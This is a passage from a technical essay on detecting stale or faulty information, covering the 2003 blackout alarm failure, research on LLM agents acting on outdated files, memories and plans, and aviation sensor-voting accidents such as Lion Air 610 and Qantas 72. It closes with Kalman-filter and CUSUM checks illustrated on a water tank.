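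MISO could tell from the mismatch that part of its picture was wrong, but not which part. A "last confirmed" time beside each line's status would have pointed the engineer to the lines that had no live data. A timer would have helped more with the forgotten schedule. If it had sounded whenever ten minutes passed without a new result, the analyst would have known by about 13:10. MISO also relied on old data to monitor important groups of lines. According to *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the task force's interim report, this kept it from seeing that FirstEnergy's grid could no longer safely lose another line.

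### An alarm system with no alarm

FirstEnergy's alarm software produced its last valid alarm at 14:14, then stalled on a single event while new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements, but there were far too many for the operators to watch, so they depended on alarms. Nothing was set up to warn them if the alarm software failed, and they took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was in good order.

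The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41. The software, still stalled, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff believed they had fixed the problem because the diagnostics showed every process running. Nobody had asked the control room whether the alarms were working. An operator first told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm.

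An ordinary heartbeat would have missed this fault after the restart, because the process was running but doing nothing useful. A heartbeat has to pass through the same steps as the information it is meant to check. For example, the control system could feed in a test fault every five minutes, and a separate timer could sound if the resulting alarm didn't reach the operators. At FirstEnergy, this timer would have sounded by about 14:20, about 45 minutes before the company lost the first of three major lines.

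The operators also had more recent information from outside. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for this, and its operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. When two sources disagree, it makes sense to check which has the more recent evidence. AEP was reporting an event from five minutes earlier, while FirstEnergy was relying on the lack of an alarm from a system that had produced none since 14:14.

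Working alarms would have given the operators a much better chance of preventing the blackout, but they might not have prevented it. FirstEnergy did not routinely analyse what would happen if it lost another line, and it had let trees grow into the space beneath its power lines. All three lines failed because they touched trees while carrying less than their emergency limits. By 15:46, only cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have averted the blackout. NERC, which set the industry's reliability rules, argues in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that "the alarm processor failed" is not a proper explanation, because the causes lay in what people and organisations did and failed to do. This is reasonable, since people had decided how to monitor the alarm system and how to test it after repairs.

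### A file that changes between reading and writing

A language model's context, the text it works from, includes the results of earlier tool calls, which don't update when the world changes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with time gaps between messages. The models often failed to account for the elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool again, and relied either too much or too little on the information already in their context.

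Suppose an agent is updating a settings file that other programs also use. At step 3 it reads version 7 of the file. At step 17 another process adds a line that blocks a stolen account, which creates version 8. At step 31 the agent raises an upload limit in its copy of version 7 and saves the whole file. This removes the added line and unblocks the stolen account, and no error appears because both saves succeeded.

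This happens easily when several agents share data. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at once under a last-write-wins rule, and work was silently overwritten in all 20 trials. *CoAgent* (2026) distinguishes a blind write, which ignores the previous contents, from a write that builds on them. At step 31, the agent saved a result that built on the old contents, but the storage system accepted it as a blind write.

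A version check prevents the loss. At step 31, the agent asks the storage system to save its change only if the file is still at version 7. The file is now at version 8, so the system rejects the save. The agent then reads version 8, makes its change there and saves again, this time on the condition that the file is still at version 8. This keeps the blocked account.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system called STORM. When STORM rejects a write, it returns the file's current contents and a list of what changed since the agent's last read, so the agent can plan again without rereading everything. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's work.

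### Which changes matter

A version check stops the agent whenever the file has changed, even if the change is irrelevant to its task. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a problem this is in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They tested 16 kinds of operation on a real database, including restarting jobs and granting access, while another program changed the data just before the agent's write. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit record, left it safe but still raised the version number.

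In this test, checking first and then writing allowed unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing with no check. The rate is high because the experimenters forced each change to happen between the check and the write, which would normally be rarer. A version check inside the write allowed no unsafe writes, but it blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe.

The alternative is to check that the conditions that make the action safe still hold. For example, the database would publish a dataset only if it was still validated and policy still allowed its publication. This also allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions the designers had listed, and it blocked no safe ones. But when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that were not on the list, it missed all five. A version check is therefore the safer default when nobody can list in advance which contents of a file matter,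 while condition checks suit routine operations with well-understood rules.

Safety also depends on whether the language model or the harness, the ordinary code that runs the model's tool calls, keeps track of the version number. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Models sometimes gave a different number from the one they had received, and the check passed by accident if another process had meanwhile raised the version to that number. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. When the harness kept the number in the same tests, there were no unsafe writes.

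Even a perfect check that runs whenever an agent writes data can miss stale information that passes between agents. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a support ticket and then revised it, while a second agent read the first version and passed its decision to others. The second agent wrote nothing, so no check ran. This happened in 3% of the sessions that included an agent like the second one. One solution is to attach the ticket's version number to the decision, so that whoever acts on it can check whether the ticket has changed.

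### Old facts in an agent's memory

Some agents save facts from conversations and retrieve them in later ones when they seem relevant. If a fact changes, the agent's memory may hold both the old and new versions. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the newer one. They gave two open models four numbered statements and explained that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact lowered accuracy to 44.6% for the smaller model and 87.8% for the larger.

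In every new error, the model repeated the obsolete fact, although the current one was in the same short list. The models may have preferred the old facts partly because these often matched common knowledge learned in training, while the "new" facts were invented. Whatever the reason, telling a model which fact is newer was not enough. It would be safer to remove obsolete facts or mark them as inactive before the model sees them.

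Facts often change without anyone saying so. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then mention a broken leg months later. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios like this and hid the two statements in long conversation histories. They asked three questions about each scenario. The first was simply whether the old fact still held. The second assumed it did, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as a plan for this week's commute, that the model could answer well only by using the new information.

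| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models without added memory software, usually answered that the old fact no longer held. But when a question assumed the fact was still true, it usually answered as if that were so. Models also did worse when the old and new statements were about different subjects, as with the leg and the commute, than when both were about the same one, such as the user's home city.

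One memory system, LightMem, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption, but still failed 99% of those. The researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, deals with conflicts as soon as new information arrives. It searches for older memories that might be affected and decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but ordinary requests remained difficult. The same team designed both the prototype and the test, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

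Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the model should conclude that the user no longer lives there. But the user might be on holiday. A good assistant would probably ask whether the user has moved, which is a reasonable way to check an old memory.

### Maps that have gone out of date

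A false memory of a place can be physically dangerous. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this with a game in which an agent must cross an eight-by-eight grid of ice without stepping into a hole. The agent had a written memory of all 64 squares. Sun and Zhang then changed some squares from ice to holes and others from holes to ice, always leaving a safe route. At every step, the agent could see both its memory and the whole current grid.

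The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a hole when about 14% of the memories were wrong and the model saw the grid as text.

| Model | No memory | Unfiltered memory | Memory after one self-check | Memory checked in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
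| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

All four models died more often with an unfiltered memory than with none, although they could also see the correct information. GPT-4o's fatal games averaged 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones. This fits the idea that the agent relied on its memory and walked straight into holes it believed were ice. For GPT-4o and Claude, most of the extra deaths disappeared when the model was asked to compare its memories with the current grid, ten at a time, and those it judged stale were deleted.

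This method depends on the model reading the current grid correctly, which some models could not do from a picture. Sun and Zhang scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it found stale memories. Qwen scored 0.887 with pictures, almost the same as with text. GLM scored above 0.88 with text but only 0.067 with pictures. It flagged "safe" memories at nearly the same rate whether the square was ice or a hole, while giving fluent reasons for its decisions.

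The agents in this experiment could see everything, so memory had little to add. A robot in a kitchen has to remember what is in the next room, so the experiment doesn't show that agents should do without memory. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, describes a mapping system called DynaMem that keeps a timestamp for each part of its map. DynaMem deletes an object from the map when its depth camera detects empty space where the object should be, but only within two metres. For places the robot can't see, the timestamp is the main clue to whether the map is still right.

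### Plans that stop being valid midway

Plans become stale too. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents 227 tasks in which something changes partway through and the original plan no longer works. In one scenario, an agent has to send insulin to a clinic. After the vehicle leaves, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours, which the agent can discover only by looking up the hours again. It then has to arrange a faster delivery. In 30 of the tasks, no solution remains after the change, and the agent should say so.

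The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 34.5%. On the hardest solvable tasks, no model got above 25%. Even with eight attempts at each task, the best model tested that way solved fewer than half. By comparing successful and failed attempts, the researchers found three common mistakes:

- The agent carried on with its original plan, often repeating the same tool call, without checking what had changed.
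- It noticed a problem but misunderstood it, for example by treating a new regulation as a technical error.
- It changed the plan but did not check that the new one had achieved the goal.

Only the first is a failure to notice stale information, and Hui and colleagues give no figure for how often each occurs. So the low scores measure the whole job of noticing a change, understanding it and recovering. The changes did make the tasks harder. All four models in a comparison did better when the researchers removed the changes, and the models ranked differently. Training on similar tasks raised the score of a small model with 4 billion parameters from 10.6% to 27.2%, partly through examples in which the agent's information was refreshed after a change.

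Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest agents can do now. *Words to World* (2026) offers some evidence on more recent models, though it tests timing in physical environments rather than stale memory. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 tasks. OpenAI's Codex met them in 8 with each of the two models tested. Opus 5 did worse in two other harnesses, so the result depends partly on the surrounding software. Agents often scheduled an action correctly, but the device was in the wrong state at a later check, or the room did not reach its target conditions by the deadline.

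## Checking a reading against limits and other sensors

A recent reading can still be wrong, and an agent can't detect this from its timestamp. It can look for such errors by checking whether the value is physically plausible and whether it matches readings from other instruments. Both checks take little effort and catch many faults, but three aviation accidents show how they can fail.

### Three checks on a single signal

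Suppose that the tank from the earlier examples is 2 m deep, that its level never moves faster than 10 mm a second, and that ripples shift each reading by up to 5 mm either way. With one reading a second, a controller could apply these rules:

| Check | Rule for the tank | Example of a fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Reject anything below 0 or above 2.00 m | A broken wire that produces −0.50 m |
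| Rate of change | Reject a jump of more than 20 mm between readings | A sudden spike to 1.90 m |
| Variation | Raise an alarm after 15 identical readings | A frozen gauge |

The limit of 20 mm allows for 10 mm of real movement and 5 mm of ripple in each of the two readings.

The number 15 is a compromise between speed and false alarms. If a healthy reading has a one-in-five chance of matching the one before it to the millimetre, the chance of 14 matches in a row is 0.2¹⁴, or about 1.6 in 10 billion. At one reading a second, a false alarm would come roughly once in 200 years. A frozen gauge would trigger the alarm within 15 seconds, and a level falling by 1 mm a second would have dropped only 15 mm by then. But the variation check works only while the true value is moving. If the pumps stop overnight and the level stays still, a healthy gauge will set off the alarm. And if electrical noise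 enters the signal downstream of the stuck part, the readings will keep varying and the alarm won't detect the fault.

The rate check needs a way to recover. If someone empties a barrel into the tank and the level really jumps by 50 mm, the controller will reject the new reading and every later one, because it is still comparing them with the old level. Designers therefore usually make the controller hold the last good value for a limited time and then start accepting readings again. A faulty reading can get through when the hold ends, as happened on Qantas flight 72.

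Several faults pass all three checks. A gauge that always reads 10 cm too high gives values that are within the tank's height, change at a believable speed and include the ripples. The same is true of a gauge that drifts by 1 mm a second, a gauge whose readings arrive five minutes late, and a pressure gauge scaled for the wrong liquid. The agent needs a second source of information to find these faults.

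### Two sensors can reveal a fault but not locate it

If one gauge shows 1.50 m and another shows 0.90 m, at least one is wrong, but the controller can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

A comparison between two gauges also has to allow for ordinary noise. If each gauge has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 mm. An alarm set at three standard deviations (8.5 mm) would go off by chance for 0.27% of readings, or about 233 times a day at one reading per second. Designers avoid this by setting a wider limit and requiring the disagreement to last. For example, the Boeing 737 has a sensor on each side that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. According to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*,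 an alert appears if the two sensors differ by more than 10° for at least ten seconds.

When this alert appeared on a flight investigated by the BEA, the French air accident bureau, the right-hand displays showed an altitude 2,000 feet lower and a speed 30 to 40 knots lower than the left-hand displays. The alerts indicated that the two sides disagreed, but the pilots had to judge which side was right.

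Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, had two angle-of-attack sensors, but an automatic system called MCAS used only one of them. If the angle of attack gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle appeared too large. On 29 October 2018, the sensor supplying MCAS was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the same false information. The aircraft crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

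KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, reports a difference of about 21° between the two sensors, more than twice the 737's alert limit, but no alert appeared. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have this alert, but a subcontractor's software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake after the aircraft entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for the next display software update.

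The missing alert mattered most during maintenance. The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, when a stall warning sounded from take-off to landing and the nose kept pitching down. The captain compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. He then cut off the electric trim, which MCAS used to move the nose. When he switched it back on during a checklist, the aircraft pitched down again, so he cut it off for the rest of the flight and the crew flew to Jakarta by hand. But in the technical log he reported only a warning light and disagreements in speed and altitude. The engineer followed the procedure for an altitude disagreement and flushed the air-pressure lines. The procedures for both disagreements included a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors, but neither required a test of their values. KNKT concluded that the crew would most likely have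 reported an angle-of-attack alert if it had appeared, and that the procedure for that alert would have revealed the faulty sensor.

The original design also relied on the pilots as a safeguard. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed US guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

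Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree. It also activates only once in response to a false angle, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is right, but keeping MCAS off when they disagree is sensible because the pilots can fly without it. A system that the aircraft can't fly without needs a way to choose between conflicting readings.

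### Three sensors and the median

With three sensors, an agent can take a vote. For a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a valve is open, it accepts the answer that at least two sensors give. For a measurement, it can use the median, which is the middle value. If three gauges show 1.50, 1.49 and 0.90 m, the median is 1.49 m. The average is 1.30 m, which is about 20 cm too low if the first two gauges are right. If only one sensor is faulty, the median never falls outside the range of the two healthy readings, however far off the faulty one is.

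Qantas flight 72 shows how a voting system can fail even when only one source is faulty. The Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when it suddenly pitched down, throwing people not wearing seat belts at the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the dive to one of the three units that process air data, which was sending brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid.

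The A330's flight computers used the median for most measurements, but not for the angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the median wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three only to filter out bad values. If either 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that source for the rest of the flight.

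Simulations that Airbus ran after the accident suggest this sequence for the first dive:

1. A spike from unit 1 made the computers hold the last good value, 2.3°.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. The hold expired after 1.2 seconds, when another spike, of 50.6°, happened to be present. The computers accepted the first value after a hold without comparing it with the other sensors.
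4. They averaged 50.6° with sensor 2's correct 2.3° and got about 26°.
5. Two automatic protections against high angles moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10° in the nose-down direction.

The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended. The computers also limited how fast the averaged value could change, to soften sudden jumps, but did not apply this limit to the first value after a hold. So the false angle entered at once and then faded slowly. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the stick had no effect.

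The ATSB lists range checks, rate limits and a comparison with the aircraft's pitch among the features that would have prevented the problem or reduced its influence. The computers did switch off one of the two protections outside a range of −10° to +30°, but they applied that range to the average. The average was 26°, within the range, even though the spike was 50.6°. It is therefore better to check readings individually before combining them.

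A plain median would also have ignored the spike, since the other two units were working normally. But Airbus had a good reason to avoid the median here, and its filter handled almost all of the many spikes on this flight. The ATSB knew of no other dive caused by the flaw in over 28 million flight hours. That rate was within the certification limit for an event this serious, although a single event is weak evidence about the true rate. The designers had not considered a source that fails repeatedly for less than a second at a time. The unit had been sending spikes for two minutes before the first dive, so counting the brief disagreements might have caught the failure. For example, the computers could have rejected any unit that disagreed with the others five times in a minute.

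### Failures with a shared cause

Voting assumes that most of the sensors are right. Suppose that each of three sensors has a probability p = 0.001 of failing in a certain period, and that they fail independently. The probability that at least two fail is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 0.000003, or 3 in a million

Suppose a single sensor fails 1,000 times in a million. If three such sensors vote and their failures are independent, two fail together about 3 times in a million, because there are three different pairs that could fail. Voting therefore seems to make the system over 300 times more reliable.

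Now suppose 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three together. This shared cause has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, far more than the 3 in a million from independent failures. Engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction. The 5% is illustrative, and the real fraction depends on the system. The table gives the number of failures per million periods.

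| Arrangement | Independent failures | Shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | – | – | 1,000 |
| Three sensors, 5% shared | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| Five sensors, 5% shared | 0.01 | 50 | 50 |
| Three sensors, 1% shared | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Adding two more sensors hardly helps, while reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% makes the system about four times more reliable.

If one of three gauges sticks too high and another too low, the median is still right because the working gauge is in the middle. A shared cause of failure is more dangerous because it tends to push sensors in the same direction, so the wrong values agree.

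XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed off the French coast on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting its three angle-of-attack sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the maintenance manual required tape over the gaps around them. Water got into at least two of the sensors and froze during the flight. Sensors 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°, according to Albright (2016), who reproduces much of the BEA's investigation report. Both angles were normal for cruising, and the aircraft was cruising when the sensors froze. Its monitoring system gave no warning.

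The flight was a check before the aircraft went back to its owner, and the crew wanted to test the automatic stall protection. They slowed down at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual set a minimum of 10,000 feet for this test. The protection never engaged because the two frozen sensors still indicated a cruising angle. The same false readings made the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays too low. At 99 knots sensor 3, which was still working, triggered a stall warning. The captain applied full thrust, but the aircraft had automatically trimmed itself fully nose-up while slowing down. The crew lost control, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

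The A320's designers connected each sensor to a different air data system, one for the captain, one for the co-pilot and one for the standby instruments. This protects against a fault in the electronics, but not against a hose that wets all the sensors at once.

A variation check that accounted for speed could have caught the fault. Sensors 1 and 2 stayed still for about 39 minutes while the aircraft climbed, descended and slowed to a third of its earlier speed. An aircraft can't do all this at a constant angle of attack. The US Department of Transportation has published a rule requiring new flight-control computers for this family of aircraft, with monitoring that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

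Frozen sensors that agree can also make an aircraft act when it shouldn't. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes a flight on which two sensors stuck at about 4.5°. At the aircraft's speed, the stall protection engaged at 4.2°, so it pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not near a stall. The third sensor was correct, but the flight computer discarded its reading because the program treated two similar values as correct.

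Even three sensors that agree can all be wrong. The US Department of Transportation issued a rule after every angle-of-attack sensor on one aircraft became blocked during a climb. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, that flight also lost its airspeed data in 2009 when its speed probes iced over. Software agents face the same problem when they compare two websites that copied their figures from the same source.

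### Making redundancy work

Sensors of different kinds share fewer causes of failure. In the tank, a float could stick in sludge that would not affect a radar gauge mounted above the water. But different instruments also disagree for harmless reasons. A pressure gauge would read 9 cm low at 0.90 m if the liquid became 10% lighter. The controller would have to tolerate a difference of at least 9 cm, so it could miss smaller faults. A prediction computed from other measurements can serve as another sensor.

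A comparison of this kind worked on Flight 888T. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. When the angle-of-attack sensors froze, the two estimates diverged and the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, appeared on a cockpit screen. The crew did not notice it, and if they had, they would still have needed to work out that a message about weight could mean a frozen angle-of-attack sensor.

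Servicing sensors separately prevents one mistake from affecting all of them. A technician can service one of three sensors, check it against the other two, and leave those for another day or another person. If the work introduces a fault, the serviced sensor will disagree with the other two. Washing an aircraft is harder to do one sensor at a time, so someone should inspect the sensor covers before the rinse starts.

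Users also need to know when the system has voted out a source, because they then have less protection. After losing one of three sensors, a system can detect a disagreement between the remaining two but can't tell which is wrong. When an A330's computers rejected a source for disagreeing with the others, they gave the crew no warning or caution message. Too many messages can be just as unhelpful. On Qantas flight 72, new cautions arrived so often that the crew could not work through the list. One message about the lost source would be more useful than a separate message for each effect of losing it.

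The message should give each sensor's value as well as the result of the vote, because the majority may be wrong. On the A321 in 2014, the fault message referred to sensor 3, the only one that was right. The crew briefly switched off its data unit, which changed nothing. Sixteen minutes later, technicians on the ground suggested that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen, which they had worked out from the three sensors' individual values.

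## Checking readings against a model of the process

The weight comparison on Flight 888T is an example of analytical redundancy, which uses a model and other measurements to calculate what a sensor should show, whereas hardware redundancy adds another sensor. Isermann explains in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* that engineers developed model-based methods because limit checks give little insight into a process and usually can't identify the fault.

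The main ideas are about fifty years old. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) included statistical tests on a filter's residuals. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984), Chow and Willsky divided the task into generating residuals and deciding what they mean. In *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (1984), Chow, Lou and colleagues pointed out that all failure detection relies on relations between measured variables. The reliability of a check therefore depends on how accurate the relation is, and models are never exact.

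### A mass balance as a second gauge

Water that enters the tank either leaves or stays there. If meters measure the flow in both directions, the controller can calculate the level without looking at the gauge:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time / area

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, 10 litres a second flow in and 12 flow out, so the level falls by 1 mm a second. After ten minutes, a gauge frozen at its starting value will read 0.60 m above the calculated level. In the first version of this example, every residual was zero when the gauge froze, because the controller assumed the flows were equal instead of measuring them.

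Operators at BP's Texas City refinery could have used this calculation on 23 March 2005, while starting up a 170-foot distillation tower. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Final Investigation Report* (2007), the display at 1:04 p.m. showed 7.9 feet of liquid and a falling level, but the liquid was actually 158 feet deep. The explosions began about 16 minutes later.

The level transmitter covered only five feet near the bottom of the tower. Once liquid had flooded it, its reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the tower heated. The operator expected the level to fall during heating, so the display seemed believable. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

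The liquid rose roughly 150 feet in just over three hours, or about nine inches a minute. A misunderstanding had delayed the flow of liquid to storage, so even a rough balance of liquid in and out would have shown that the tower was filling. But the startup procedure did not tell the operator to calculate one, and the operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit but not the flow in. In 15 of the unit's last 19 startups, the level had gone above the transmitter's range, leaving operators with no ready way to tell how much liquid the tower held.

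### The Kalman filter's test

In a mass balance, small errors in the flow meters add up. If one meter is wrong by half a litre a second, the calculated level is off by 15 mm after a minute and 0.9 m after an hour. A gauge is noisy, but in normal operation its errors don't accumulate. The Kalman filter combines the calculated level with the gauge reading.

Suppose that the filter's prediction has a standard deviation of 1 cm and the gauge has one of 2 cm. The flows are equal, the last estimate was 150 cm, and the gauge now shows 156 cm. One cycle of the filter works like this:

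1. Predict the level. With equal flows, the prediction is 150 cm. Its variance, P, is 1² = 1 cm².
2. Calculate the residual, which is 156 − 150 = 6 cm.
3. Calculate how much the residual should vary. The errors in the prediction and the gauge are independent, so their variances add: S = P + R = 1 + 4 = 5 cm².
4. Test the reading by dividing the squared residual by S: 36 / 5 = 7.2.
5. If the reading passes, correct the estimate by a fraction K = P / S = 0.2 of the residual.
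6. Update the variance. A correction reduces it to (1 − K) × P = 0.8 cm², and the model's errors over the next second add 0.2 cm², which brings P back to 1 cm².

If the model and its noise figures are right, the result of step 4 follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and only 1% of healthy readings give a result above 6.63. The filter uses 6.63 as its limit and rejects this reading for exceeding it. The limit is equivalent to √(6.63 × 5), or about 5.8 cm, either side of the predicted value.

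At one reading a second, a threshold that rejects 1% of healthy readings will reject about 36 an hour. That does little harm if the filter just skips them, but an alarm that went off that often would be useless to a person.

The test also can't distinguish a jump in the gauge's readings from a real jump in the water level. If the water rose by 6 cm, the filter would reject three readings (ignoring noise) and accept the fourth, because P grows by 0.2 cm² with each rejection and the limit widens with it. After a real rise of 20 cm, it would reject 277 readings, which takes over four and a half minutes. A long run of rejections is therefore a sign that the estimate may be wrong.

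### A drift that the filter follows

Now suppose that the water stays at 1.50 m while the gauge drifts downwards by 1 mm with every reading. At first the estimate lags behind the gauge and the residual grows. But each correction moves the estimate by 0.2 of the residual, and once the residual reaches 5 mm, each correction is 0.2 × 5 = 1 mm. The estimate then falls exactly as fast as the gauge drifts, so the residual stays at 5 mm:

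steady residual = drift per reading / K = 1 mm / 0.2 = 5 mm

Squaring this and dividing by S gives 0.5² / 5 = 0.05, far below the threshold of 6.63, so the drift alone would never trigger the test. After 600 readings, the gauge is 600 mm too low and the estimate is 596 mm too low.

So the test is best at catching the less harmful fault. If the filter had accepted the single 6 cm jump, its estimate would have moved by only 1.2 cm, and later readings would soon have corrected it.

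A lower gain would make the drift easier to see. With K = 0.05, the steady residual would be 20 mm. But the filter would also be slower to follow a real change that the model had missed.

### Adding up small residuals

A residual of 5 mm is unremarkable once, but a healthy gauge would not keep producing an average of 5 mm in the same direction. As Bourazas explains in lecture slides on process control, a test that uses only the current reading throws away the useful information in recent history. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total:

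new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − k)

Here z is how far the reading falls below the prediction, in standard deviations of the residual. The reference value k is subtracted at each step so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold H. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, is used to detect upward drift.

Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, set k to half of the shift that the test should detect. They estimate the average number of readings before an alarm with a formula from the statistician David Siegmund:

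average readings = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where b = H + 1.166

Δ is the average amount by which z exceeds k. For the drifting gauge with H = 20, the calculation is:

- The residual's standard deviation is √5 = 2.236 cm, so a shift of 0.5 cm is 0.2236 standard deviations, and k is 0.1118.
- With the drift, Δ = 0.2236 − 0.1118 = 0.1118. Then b = 21.166 and 2Δb = 4.733, so the average delay is (0.009 + 4.733 − 1) / 0.025, or about 150 readings.
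- With a healthy gauge, Δ = 0 − 0.1118 = −0.1118, so the average time to a false alarm is (113.6 − 4.733 − 1) / 0.025, or about 4,300 readings.

The gauge would be about 15 cm wrong at the alarm, compared with 60 cm after ten minutes without an alarm. In practice the delay would be a few readings longer, because the residual takes time to build up to 5 mm. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes Siegmund's approximations as fairly accurate for small shifts like this one.

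At one reading a second, one false alarm in 4,300 readings means a false alarm every 72 minutes, or every 36 minutes if the controller watches for drift in both directions. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect drift. The table applies the same formula to a test for drift in one direction.

| Threshold H | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
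| 10 | 63 readings | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 150 readings | 72 minutes |
| 30 | 239 readings | 12 hours |
| 40 | 328 readings | 4.6 days |

Doubling the threshold from 20 to 40 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 90 times rarer. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that, for this test in general, the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows about linearly. A threshold of 40 is probably better for this tank. The gauge would be 33 cm wrong when the alarm sounded, which still leaves 17 cm before a full tank overflows.

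These figures assume that the model is right on average. Suppose the inflow meter reads 5% high on a flow of 10 litres a second. The predicted level then rises 0.25 mm a second too fast, which produces a steady residual of 1.25 mm even when the gauge is working correctly. With H = 20, the average time between false alarms drops from 72 minutes to about 19. Designers therefore need to measure residuals on the real system before choosing a threshold.

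### A leak or a faulty gauge?

A leak could produce exactly the same readings and residuals as the drifting gauge. Suppose the outlet pipe cracks and an extra 2 litres a second escape. The water level falls by 1 mm a second and a working gauge shows this, but a model that calculates the flows from the valve settings still predicts a constant level. Here the filter is right to follow the gauge, and its estimate stays within 4 mm of the true level.

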